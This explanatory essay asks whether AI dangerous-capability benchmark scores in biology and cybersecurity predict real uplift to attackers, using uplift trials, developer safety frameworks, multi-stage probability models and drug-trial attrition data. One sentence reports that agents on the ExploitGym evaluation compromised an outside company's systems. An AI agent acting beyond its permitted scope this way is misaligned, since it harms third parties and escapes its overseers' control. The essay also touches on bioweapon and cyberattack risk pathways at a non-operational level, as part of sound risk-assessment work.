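# Do early benchmark pass rates predict real-world uplift in hazardous AI capabilities?

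## Early tests, later outcomes and the stages between them

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous capabilities, especially the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. No one can stage the harmful outcome as an experiment, so testers use proxy tests, which are early, easy measurements that stand in for a later outcome that is difficult, dangerous or impossible to observe. The usual proxy is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets testers compare AI models. A model's pass rate is the share of tasks it gets right. The main concern is uplift, which is how much better people do with an AI model than similar people do without it.

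In 2025, a high test score in biology was followed by a trial that found no significant benefit to novices doing laboratory work. Early in the year, OpenAI's language model o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post on the trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place that summer and gave the leading models to about half of 153 novices. Of the novices with models, 5.2% completed the core workflow, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. Only nine people completed it in all, which is too few to rule out a modest effect. The result still surprised most domain experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate forecasts), according to METR.

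### What the biology benchmarks contain

The virologists' questions came from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), developed by SecureBio, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The test has 322 deliberately hard questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong, and more than one of the listed answers may be right. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the test, novices using language models scored 28%, and the latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own. The novices therefore scored about half as high as the latest models alone. Some of that gap may exist because the models tested alone were newer, but it is a first sign that people using a model do not automatically match its score.

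LAB-Bench (2024) covers a wider range of biological desk work. Its tasks include finding a fact in the research literature, reading figures and tables, looking up database entries, working with DNA sequences and finding the error in a laboratory protocol. It uses multiple-choice questions to make grading easy, and it gives the model the relevant figure instead of the paper that contained it. Several parts of LAB-Bench are now close to saturation, the point at which models score too high for a benchmark to distinguish between them.

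*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), the successor to LAB-Bench, shows how much a score can depend on the format of the test. Its more than 1,900 tasks cover similar abilities, but most have open answers, and many require the model to find or read a paper or file for itself. Accuracy was 26 to 46 points lower than on the original, depending on the model and the type of task. This drop came from more realistic desk work alone, without testing human users or laboratory work.

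Neither VCT nor LAB-Bench tests physical lab work. Hong and colleagues say the missing elements include hands-on skill and tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and usually learned through practice or from a teacher. They also say that benchmarks don't measure whether a novice can get an expert-level answer from a model or apply it correctly over weeks of work.

### Five kinds of evidence

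Evidence about a dangerous capability can come from five places, each nearer to actual harm than the one before.

| Evidence | What happens | Can anyone measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | A model answers questions or solves set exercises | Yes, again for each new model |
| Person with a model, written tasks | People answer questions or write plans, some with a model and some without | Yes |
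| Person with a model, practical tasks | People do physical work in a laboratory, or attack a simulated network | Yes, but slowly, and in biology with harmless materials |
| Complete project | Someone carries the whole undertaking from start to finish | Partly for cyber, hardly at all for biology |
| Attempt in the world | Someone tries to cause harm | Not by experiment |

A complete project itself has many stages. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the think-tank RAND, calls getting information out of a model one small step on the pathway to a biological attack. The attacker would still have to obtain materials, design, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. Each stage must succeed before the next can. The conversion rate is the share of attempts passing one stage that also pass the next, and attrition is the share that don't. To forecast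 harm from a benchmark score, one would likewise need to know how success in each row of the table carries over to the row below, and nobody has good figures for the bottom rows.

The work in the top two rows needs only a computer, so biologists call it in silico. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) is an example of the written kind. It recruited ten people from fields such as English and philosophy to do multiple-choice and written tasks over two months, and 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience to do longer coding tasks. The tasks included VCT and LAB-Bench.

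Practical tasks require either a wet lab, where people do physical experiments with cells, DNA or chemicals, or a cyber range, a simulated computer network where a multi-step attack can take place safely. Time is a bigger obstacle than money. METR puts the cost of the 2025 laboratory trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the benchmark VCT and $2.9 million for the benchmark LAB-Bench. But the trial took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. A developer often has only days or a few weeks between the end of training and a planned release, which is enough time to run a benchmark but far too little for such a trial.

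Measuring uplift on a complete biological weapons project would involve making the weapon's components, which would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, as Hindustan Times explains. A team at Microsoft designed 76,000 modified DNA sequences for dangerous pathogens to show how such sequences could get past the screening at companies that sell DNA, but never made any of them after a warning that doing so might look like the pursuit of bioweapons. Publicly disclosed experiments have used benign agents, and they have not shown whether models help with real pathogens or with sustaining production long enough to make a weapon at scale.

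Testers can go further with software, because the web browser on a test machine is the same one the public uses. In 2026 OpenAI's specialists set its model Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. Such a test still leaves out the organisation around the software, whose staff may notice an intruder and respond. Cyber testing has also produced a real-world observation by accident, when agents working on an evaluation named ExploitGym compromised the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. The incident is evidence of what models can do on real systems, but not of uplift, because no attacker was using them.

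The only evidence on deliberate biological attacks is a short historical record. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, remain the deadliest biological attack in the country's modern history. There are too few cases to compare attackers who used a model with those who didn't. The rarity of attacks despite so many trained biologists also suggests that lack of skill is not the only constraint. If so, an increase in skill would not necessarily produce a proportional increase in attacks.

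The stages after production matter too. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people on the Tokyo subway with sarin, a nerve agent it had made. The cult had planned to release the sarin as an aerosol, which could have killed hundreds or more, but never worked out how. Most AI evaluations in biology cover designing and producing an agent in a laboratory, but not releasing it, which is the stage where Aum Shinrikyo's plan failed.

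### Why a pass rate is not uplift

A pass rate is an absolute score that belongs to a model. Uplift is a difference between two groups of people:

uplift = success rate of people with the model − success rate of similar people without it

Researchers often express the same comparison as a risk ratio, which is one group's success rate divided by the other's. A ratio of 1 means no uplift. Neither formula includes the model's own score.

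Suppose a model has a 90% pass rate on troubleshooting questions. Two groups of 100 novices then attempt the procedure the questions cover, one group with the model and the other with a search engine. In each group, 80 people work out what to do, and one in eight of those has the manual skill to finish. Ten people finish in each group, so the uplift is zero. Now suppose the information is much harder to find online, so only 16 people in the search-engine group work out what to do. Only 2 of them finish, again one in eight, compared with 10 in the model group. The pass rate is still 90%, but the uplift is now 8 percentage points and the risk ratio is 5.

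The change was in the baseline, which is how far people get without the model. Results also depend on how well people use the model. METR describes a trial's result as the combined effect of the model's maximum capability and the participants' ability to draw on it, and many participants may be slow to learn. A finding of no uplift can therefore mean that the model had nothing to add, that the hard part was manual skill, or that participants asked the wrong questions. These explanations lead to different expectations about the next model, and a benchmark score does not help to choose between them.

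### How developers use the tests

For some years, a developer whose model did worse than experts on questions about laboratory biology could argue that the model was not dangerous, because it could hardly teach people answers it did not know. METR writes that companies could rely on this argument until recently, but that models now outperform experts on most of the biology benchmarks, so those tests are no longer sufficient on their own. Developers cannot make this argument for a model with high scores, but high scores do not demonstrate uplift either.

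In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people with a basic scientific or technical background to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, because the model's results had improved. The company applied stricter protections, AI Safety Level 3, and called the step precautionary, without claiming to have shown that the model gave such help. The following month, Ho and Berg (2025) used this decision in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* to raise the question of what the companies' tests measure.

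Anthropic has since moved away from simple cut-offs. It rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and now publishes Risk Reports that quantify the risk across all its deployed models (Anthropic, 2026). The first model it assessed under the new policy was Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the company's safety documentation, the model saturated many of the concrete evaluations, so the conclusion that catastrophic risk remained low involved judgment calls.

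Anthropic's assessments now use two levels of chemical and biological capability. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new ones. In June 2026, Anthropic accepted that Claude Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 and judged that it fell short of CB-2, but said the second judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* objects that most of the case rests on exercises with possibly fewer than ten human experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. Expert exercises are closer to real-world outcomes than question sets are, but with so few participants, one unusual person can sway the result.

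Google still treats low benchmark scores as some reassurance, although it defines the danger by the harm people could do with a model's help. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) sets the threshold for these weapons at uplift to actors with low to medium resources that is large enough to add expected harm at a severe scale, compared with a baseline without generative AI. That baseline would still include search engines and textbooks. To judge how close a model is to this critical level, Google runs early warning evaluations with alert thresholds set below it, drawing on test results and expert assessment. For updated versions of a model, it may run a lighter set of tests, including automated benchmarks, to confirm that the model remains below the threshold.

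OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model with High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a model that reaches Critical also requires safeguards during development. The company treats the GPT-5.6 models of August 2026 as High in both biology and cybersecurity. The Critical threshold for cybersecurity depends on what a model can do by itself rather than on uplift to people. A model reaches it by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention, or by planning and executing a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

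When Astra approached the Critical threshold, OpenAI first reasoned as Anthropic had about biology. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability, and it tightened its security controls on that basis. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of building attacks from known software flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent ones and combined the results with the expert-led work on the browser and operating system. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. It had said in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it would revise the framework, but in late October Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber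 threshold* (2026) still cited the April 2025 version for the definition of Critical.

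## How success rates combine across stages

A benchmark usually covers one or two stages of an undertaking that has many. How much a higher score changes the chance of finishing depends on the other stages too. The basic rule for combining them is multiplication:

end-to-end success = success rate at stage 1 × success rate at stage 2 × … × success rate at the last stage

Each number in the product is the share of attempts reaching a stage that pass it. In a hypothetical project with five stages, suppose these rates are 0.8, 0.5, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.3. Of 10,000 attempts, 8,000 pass the first stage, 4,000 the second, 2,400 the third, 480 the fourth and 144 the fifth. The end-to-end success rate is about 1.4%, even though three of the five stages have pass rates of at least 50%.

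In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use this product for both cyberattacks and biological attacks. They note that it is exact, because it is the chain rule of probability, and that it does not require the stages to be independent. But each rate must be conditional on success at every earlier stage. If someone lists ten stages, gives each a 70% chance without considering the stages before it, and multiplies, the result is about 3%. That figure may depend more on the length of the list than on the difficulty of the project.

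Small errors in the rates also compound. If every rate in the invented project were a fifth lower, the total would be 0.5%, and if every rate were a fifth higher, 3.6%. Anterola and colleagues give an example for intrusions into company networks, using rates from an earlier ransomware study. Their central total is 8.4%, but varying the rates for just two uncertain phases moves it between about 5% and 12%.

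### Bottlenecks

Improving the stage where most attempts fail helps most. The table shows what would happen to the invented project if one stage never failed and the others stayed the same.

| Stage | Success rate | End-to-end rate if this stage never failed | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.8% | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.9% | 2 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 2.4% | 1.67 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 7.2% | 5 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 4.8% | 3.33 |

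Raising a stage's success rate to 100% divides the overall success rate by that stage's old rate. The first stage already succeeds 80% of the time, so perfecting it would multiply the overall rate by only 1.25, while perfecting the fourth would multiply it by 5. Perfecting all of the first three stages would raise the overall rate to only 6%, which is still lower than it would be if only the fourth were perfected.

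This matters for biology because the tests focus on the stages that depend on information. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and find that existing tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test, mostly measure the first stage and parts of the third. The other stages depend more on materials, practical skill or getting past safeguards. They conclude that even very large uplift on information may barely raise overall success while the physical stages remain very unlikely to succeed. If the first three stages of the invented project were desk work and the last two were practical, a model that guaranteed success in the desk work would still leave 94% of attempts failing.

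The same improvement at one stage raises the overall success rate more when another stage has already become easier. Perfecting the first stage adds less than half a percentage point to the original total of 1.4%, but if the fourth stage were already perfect, it would add 1.8 points, taking the total from 7.2% to 9%. Perfecting the fourth and fifth stages together multiplies the original total by nearly 17. A capability that makes little difference today could therefore matter later if another stage becomes easier or disappears.

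Some stages also have more than one way through. An intruder may get into a network by deceiving an employee or by exploiting a flaw in the software, and needs only one of these to work. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is:

success at the stage = 1 − (chance that route 1 fails × chance that route 2 fails × …)

Adding a second independent route with a 20% chance of success to the fourth stage raises that stage's chance from 20% to 36%, and the whole project's from 1.4% to 2.6%. Anterola and colleagues warn that a model with only one route for obtaining materials or for release understates the danger if an attacker could switch to another. Sometimes trying one route rules out the rest, for example because a failed attempt would expose the attacker. Then the extra routes help only by letting the attacker pick a better one.

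### Why separate pass rates do not give the joint rate

Testers often cannot follow the same people from one stage to the next. They may know the pass rates for a planning test and a laboratory test, each taken by a whole group, but they cannot work out from those two rates alone how many people would pass both.

Suppose 60% of people pass each of two tests. If the same people pass both, the joint pass rate is 60%. If nobody fails both, the 40% who fail the first and the 40% who fail the second are different people, which leaves 20% who pass both. The joint rate can therefore be anything from 20% to 60%. These limits are called the Fréchet bounds. Multiplying the two pass rates gives 36%, which is correct only if people who pass one test are just as likely as everyone else to pass the other.

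For any number of stages, n, the upper bound on the end-to-end rate is the lowest of the separate pass rates. The lower bound is the sum of the pass rates minus (n − 1), or zero if that is negative. If the five rates in the invented project were separate pass rates rather than conversion rates, the end-to-end rate could be anywhere from 0% to 20%.

Differences in skill usually raise the joint rate above the simple product, because people who do well at one stage tend to do well at others. Suppose half the people in the two-test example are skilled and pass each test 90% of the time, while the rest pass each test 30% of the time. The average pass rate is still 60%, but 81% of the skilled half pass both tests, compared with 9% of the others. The joint rate is therefore 45% instead of 36%.

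The gap grows with the number of stages. Suppose the skilled half pass the five stages of the invented project at rates of 100%, 80%, 90%, 35% and 50%, and the other half at 60%, 20%, 30%, 5% and 10%. The averages are still 80%, 50%, 60%, 20% and 30%, but about 6.3% of people finish, more than four times the 1.4% that comes from multiplying the averages. Nearly all of those who finish are skilled. Success at different stages can also be negatively correlated, for instance if the people who are best at desk work have the least laboratory experience.

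Skill differences also affect forecasts of uplift. In the two-test example, 75% of the people who pass the first test also pass the second, because three-quarters of those who pass the first are skilled. Now suppose an AI model gives everyone a 90% chance of passing the first test, up from an average of 60%, but doesn't help with the second. A forecaster who assumed that 75% would still pass the second test would expect 67.5% of people to pass both. The real figure would be 54%, up from 45% without the model, because more less-skilled people would reach the second test and only 60% of those taking it would pass.

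One remedy is to calculate separately for each kind of attacker, as Anterola and colleagues do in their biological model. The conversion rates for each kind then already reflect the skill that helps at several stages. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) suggest modeling attackers' skill as a common cause of success at several steps. The most direct remedy is to have the same people do the whole sequence. The completion rates from the 2025 laboratory trial are joint rates of this kind, so they require no assumption about how the separate tasks relate.

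### Retries

So far each attempt has had one try at every stage, but people who fail can try again. If the tries are independent and each has success rate p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Ten full attempts at the invented project raise the chance of finishing from 1.4% to about 13%. If the person can instead try each stage up to ten times before moving on, the chance rises to about 87%. Success is then almost certain at each of the first three stages, 89% likely at the fourth and 97% likely at the fifth.

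The difference is so large because each full attempt has to pass the three earlier stages again before it reaches the hard fourth stage. Ten full attempts lead to only 2.4 tries at that stage on average, while repeating single stages allows up to ten. Repeating single stages also takes less work, with an average of about 12 tries across all stages, compared with about 25 for ten full attempts that each stop at the first failure.

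A person can repeat a stage only if they notice that it failed and still have what the previous stage produced. Suppose a failure at the fourth stage goes unnoticed until the end, when there is no time to start again. Even with ten tries at each of the other four stages, the chance of finishing falls from 87% to about 19%. A model that helped people recognise failures could therefore make them much more likely to finish, even if it didn't improve the chance of success on the first try.

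Each question in the Virology Capabilities Test makes clear that an experiment has gone wrong. A high score is therefore evidence that a model can help diagnose a failure, but not that a novice would notice the failure or fix it.

The retry formula assumes that each try has the same chance of success, even after earlier failures, which may be far from true. A success rate of 20% could mean that everyone has a one-in-five chance on each try, or that one person in five can do the step and the others never will. A test that gives each person one try cannot distinguish between these cases. With ten tries, 89% of people would succeed in the first case but only 20% in the second. If the fourth stage were of the second kind, the chance of finishing the invented project would again be about 19%, no matter how well people noticed their mistakes.

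But people who understand why they failed may do better next time. Each try also uses up time, money and materials, and may attract attention. A 5% risk of discovery on each try compounds to about 40% over ten.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, treats perseverance, the willingness to keep going after failure, as a separate input to the estimate of laboratory success. He finds only indirect evidence on it. A laboratory trial with a fixed deadline measures success at one level of effort, and someone with more time and determination might do better.

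### From success to expected harm

A success rate describes what happens once someone tries. To estimate harm, one also has to know how many people try, how often, and how much damage each success does. The methodology from Murray, Barrett and colleagues multiplies four factors:

expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × success rate per attempt × damage per success

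Suppose 100 actors each attempt the hypothetical project twice a year, and each success causes $1 million of damage. At a success rate of 1.44%, the expected total is 2.88 successes and $2.88 million of damage a year. To avoid counting retries twice, the success rate should include repeated tries at a single stage, and only restarting the whole project should count as a new attempt.

Benchmark scores relate most directly to the success rate, but AI could change all four factors. It could attract people who would not otherwise have tried, speed up attempts, or help people reach more valuable targets. If it raised each factor by 50%, expected harm would be about five times as high.

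Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the four factors to nine kinds of cyberattack. They estimated that the AI systems of the time increased the risk in seven of them. No single factor accounted for most of the increase across the nine. The estimates came from human experts and language models simulating experts, not from counts of real attacks, and they advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

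The factors may also influence one another. If an attack became easier, more people might try it. The methodology does not model this link between the success rate and the number of actors, so its estimate of AI's effect could be too low.

### Which actors are most likely to succeed

Average success rates hide large differences between a lone amateur and a government laboratory. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, compared them using a simple model of a biological attack as a risk chain, a series of steps that an actor must complete. According to *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), the chain runs from a harmful intention through an idea, biological data and a living agent to testing and release.

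Actors' power in the model follows a power law, so there are a great many weak actors and very few strong ones. An actor's chance of passing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve, from low for weak actors towards certainty for strong ones. The question is whether there are enough weak actors to make up for their low chance of completing the chain.

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose 10,000 weak actors each have a 10% chance of success at each step, and 10 strong actors each have a 90% chance. Each actor makes one attempt.

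| Steps in the chain | Expected successes by weak actors | Expected successes by strong actors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 1 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 100 | 8.1 |

With five steps, nearly all the expected successes come from the ten strong actors. Removing a step multiplies the weak group's expected successes by ten but the strong group's by only about 1.1, so with three steps the weak group has more. *Who Should We Fear More* reaches the same general result with its full model. If an attack occurs, a powerful actor is the more likely source, but weaker actors can quickly become the more likely source as the number of necessary steps falls.

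The same help can therefore improve some people's chances much more than others'. Once a step is certain to succeed, it no longer lowers the overall chance of success. In the example, this makes the weak actors ten times as likely to succeed but barely changes the strong actors' chances.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) uses Sandberg and Nelson's result to argue that ESM3, an AI model for biology, need not help with every step to matter. By the paper's subjective assessment, ESM3 could make four of seven steps easier, which would in effect shorten the chain. But actors can still fail at an easier step. If help doubled the weak actors' chance of success at four of the five steps in the table, their expected successes would rise sixteenfold, from 0.1 to 1.6, but the strong actors would still be well ahead.

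When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one does most to limit what actors can achieve, as Sandberg and Nelson also found. Montague (2023) argues in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* that the hardest step by far is finding out how a newly designed agent would spread in the real world. He estimates that this is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the steps before it, and concludes that only actors with great resources could manage it. If he is right, help with the earlier steps would do little for anyone else. But his figures come from theoretical argument rather than measurement, and his case covers only new agents that could spread widely.

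*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, instead places most of the risk with poorly resourced people and groups, arguing that many of them would want to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available. The disagreement is partly about how many hard steps would remain after AI had helped, and partly about how many people would try.

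Righetti estimates answers to both questions for one scenario, an epidemic caused by an individual or a very small group. He builds on Sandberg and Nelson's work but sorts people by training. He estimates that about 150,000 people have a doctorate in laboratory biology and the money to make an attempt, and that about 20 million have a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. He assumes that roughly 20% of the first group and 1% of the second could make a virus in a laboratory without help from AI, and that the doctorate holders are about ten times as likely to try.

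He then supposes that AI raises the share of the bachelor's group who could make a virus by 10 percentage points and also helps with planning an attack. The number of people worldwide who could succeed rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The annual chance of such an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups he considers less likely to try. His 90% range for the 1.05% figure is 0.15% to 12.75%. Six subject experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave a median rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, also with wide ranges.

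## How many candidates survive each stage of biological screening

Nobody can measure how often success at one stage of a biological attack leads to success at the next, but drug developers have recorded how often this happens in their own work. They take large numbers of candidate substances through a fixed series of tests, and since 2007 US law has required them to register clinical trials.

### From the first screen to the first human trial

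Drug discovery often begins with high-throughput screening, in which machines test many compounds against a biological target, usually a protein involved in a disease. Scannell, Bosley and colleagues report in *Predictive validity in drug discovery* that some searches for antibacterial drugs around 2000 covered about 10 million compounds. A compound that shows activity is called a hit. In hit confirmation, researchers repeat the test to remove false positives. In lead optimisation, chemists repeatedly make and test variants of the confirmed hits until they have a compound good enough to try in animals.

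Companies rarely publish how many candidates pass each of these steps. *What is the impact of patient recruitment on offshoring of clinical trials?* cites an estimate by the European industry federation EFPIA that roughly one or two of every 10,000 substances made in laboratories become medicines. Between about 8% and 14% of the drugs that enter human trials win approval, depending on the dataset, so only about 7 to 25 of the 10,000 substances would reach a human trial. The calculation is crude, partly because companies often try one substance against several diseases, but it suggests that more than 99% of the substances that fail do so before human trials.

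Success at one early step can even make success at the next less likely. In Lubroth's interview *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell, a drug researcher, says companies used to optimise their hits first for potency, meaning a strong effect at a low dose. Many of the resulting compounds were very poor in other important ways, and more realistic tests revealed this too late to fix them.

The best figures for animal tests cover only treatments for acute injuries in small rodents. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a systematic review, examined 1,257 studies of these treatments. Human trials for the same or a related condition followed 251 of the studies, or 20%. The review also classified 83 drugs that had reached human trials and had enough clinical data. Regulators had approved three of them as new drugs for the condition tested in the animals, and four more with caveats.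 Another 29 had approval for a different condition.

The 20% shouldn't be multiplied by the approval rate, because it is a share of studies rather than drugs, and several studies may concern the same drug. Acute injuries may also be unusually hard to treat. But the low approval rate fits Scannell's more general point in the interview. Around 90% of projects fail in people, and presumably nearly all of them had worked well in earlier tests on mice and cell cultures.

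### The three clinical phases

Phase 1 trials test a drug's safety and dose, usually in 20 to 100 people. Phase 2 trials look for signs that the drug works, in up to several hundred patients. Phase 3 trials test it in hundreds or thousands of patients, often against an existing treatment. The company can then apply to a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for approval.

The Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), a trade group, and the data companies Informa and QLS measured the conversion rates for 2011 to 2020 across 9,704 development programmes at 1,779 companies. They found that 52.0% of programmes in Phase 1 went on to Phase 2, 28.9% of those in Phase 2 went on to Phase 3, and 57.8% of those in Phase 3 went on to an application. Regulators approved 90.6% of the applications. At these rates, 1,000 programmes entering Phase 1 would lead to 520 in Phase 2,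 150 in Phase 3, 87 applications and 79 approvals.

The success rate is lowest in Phase 2, where a drug first has to show that it works. The overall approval rate would rise from 7.9% to about 15% if every drug passed Phase 1, or to about 27% if every drug passed Phase 2 instead. Phase 3 has a higher success rate than Phase 2 even though its trials are larger and more demanding, probably because companies take only their most promising drugs that far.

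*Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) found an overall rate nearly twice as high, 13.8%. The study used trial records from January 2000 to October 2015 to follow 41,040 industry programmes, each testing one drug for one disease.

| Step | BIO, Informa and QLS, 2011–2020 | Wong and colleagues, 2000–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 to Phase 2 | 52.0% | 66.4% |
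| Phase 2 to Phase 3 | 28.9% | about 49% |
| Phase 3 to approval | 52.4% | 59.0% |
| Phase 1 to approval | 7.9% | 13.8% |

The paper reports 58.3% for the step from Phase 2 to Phase 3, but this seems to be an error, because it is identical to its figure for infectious diseases alone. The 49% in the table is the average of the paper's nine disease groups, weighted by size, and is consistent with the other totals.

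Much of the gap between the two datasets probably comes from missing records. BIO calculates its overall figure by multiplying the rates observed at each phase, which Wong and colleagues call the phase-by-phase method. Suppose 100 programmes start Phase 1, 50 reach Phase 2 and 25 reach Phase 3, so 25% get through both phases. If the Phase 2 records of ten successful programmes are missing, the database shows only 40 programmes in Phase 2 and 15 moving on to Phase 3. The two rates become 40% and 37.5%, and their product is 15% instead of the true 25%.

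To correct for this, Wong and colleagues assumed that any drug with a Phase 3 trial must have passed Phase 2, and filled in the missing step. They then followed each programme along its whole path. They report that the phase-by-phase method gives only 6.9% on the same data, half their own figure of 13.8%. The phase rates they print for that method multiply to 8.7%, still far below 13.8%. A weakness of the correction is that it counts the few drugs that really do skip Phase 2 as having passed it.

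Unfinished programmes also affect the overall rate, which is 13.8% even though the three phase rates in the right-hand column multiply to 19%. The published counts imply that about 8,800 of the 41,040 programmes had passed Phase 1 but were still in a later phase when the data ended. Wong and colleagues counted these as successes at the phases they had passed, but left them out of the overall rate. At the rates in the table, nearly 40% of them would win approval, well above 13.8%, so leaving them out makes the overall rate too low.

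The success rate also depends on what counts as one candidate. Companies often test a drug against several diseases, and most of those programmes may fail even if the drug eventually reaches patients. When Wong and colleagues counted only the main disease for each drug, the overall success rate rose to 21.6%.

A single set of trial records can therefore support an overall success rate from about 7% to 22%, even though the records cover legal, registered work by identifiable companies. Far less data is available on attacks, so it would not be surprising if two careful estimates of their conversion rates differed this much.

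#### The same early rate, different outcomes

Approval rates also vary widely by disease. In the data from Wong and colleagues, 3.4% of cancer programmes ended in approval, compared with 33.4% of infectious disease vaccine programmes. Their Phase 1 pass rates were much closer, at 57.6% for cancer and 76.8% for vaccines. Heart disease programmes and brain and nervous system programmes had almost the same Phase 1 pass rate, about 73%, but 25.5% of the heart programmes won approval, compared with 15.0% of the brain and nervous system programmes.

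| Type of programme | Passed Phase 1 | Approved in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 57.6% | 3.4% |
| Brain and nervous system | 73.2% | 15.0% |
| Heart and circulation | 73.3% | 25.5% |
| Vaccines for infectious diseases | 76.8% | 33.4% |

The Phase 1 rates alone would have correctly predicted the order of these four groups, but not that a gap of 19 percentage points between the lowest and highest would become a tenfold difference by the end.

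*AI companies run virtual drug trials* (KSL, October 2026) reports that around 12% of drug candidates win approval and that this share has changed little in decades. *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) also reports that success rates across the industry are holding steady, although drugs developed with AI at smaller companies have done better in Phase 1.

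### Have better early results carried through for AI-discovered drugs?

Drugs discovered with AI are a useful test case because AI could improve an early stage without improving the later ones. In the first widely cited count, published in 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues searched the pipelines of more than 100 companies built around AI and found 75 compounds that had entered clinical trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that 21 of the 24 compounds with Phase 1 results succeeded (about 87%), but only 4 of the 10 with Phase 2 results did.

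The Phase 1 result is hard to explain by luck. Historical estimates of the industry's Phase 1 success rate run from 40% to 65%, and even at 65%, 24 drugs would produce 21 or more successes only about 1% of the time. The Phase 2 result could be luck. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* treats the 40% as an improvement on an industry average of 29%, but at a true rate of 29%, ten drugs would produce four or more successes about a third of the time.

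One explanation for the difference between the phases is that they test different things. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review, points out that Phase 1 mainly tests properties of the molecule, such as its safety and how the body absorbs and removes it. AI seems good at designing molecules that behave well in these ways. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the chosen target helps patients, which depends on the biology of the disease, so a well-designed molecule aimed at the wrong target will still fail.

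AI may also explain less of the Phase 1 advantage than it seems to. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an argument by Bender and colleagues that most AI-derived programmes use well-established biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. If so, comparing them with ordinary drugs aimed at equally familiar targets would be fairer, and might shrink the advantage.

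#### The counts from 2026

Larger counts have since appeared, but their Phase 2 results conflict. Roland compares AI programmes at smaller companies with other programmes at companies of similar size. Over the latest three-year period, 75% of the AI programmes passed Phase 1, a much higher rate than for the other programmes, but the two groups did about equally well in Phase 2. Heffernan's *AI is finding drugs faster* summarises an analysis in *Cancer Treatment Reviews* that counted 129 AI-enabled drugs that had entered human trials by March 2026. The analysis found a success rate of 77.8% in Phase 1 but only 19.5% in Phase 2.

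| Group of drugs | Passed Phase 1 | Passed Phase 2 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All drugs, BIO data | 52.0% | 28.9% | 9,704 programmes, 2011–2020 |
| AI drugs, Jayatunga and colleagues | 87.5% | 40% | 24 drugs in Phase 1, 10 in Phase 2 |
| AI drugs at smaller companies, Roland | 75% | level with similar companies | A small, vetted set over three years |
| AI drugs, *Cancer Treatment Reviews* | 77.8% | 19.5% | 129 drugs in trials by March 2026 |

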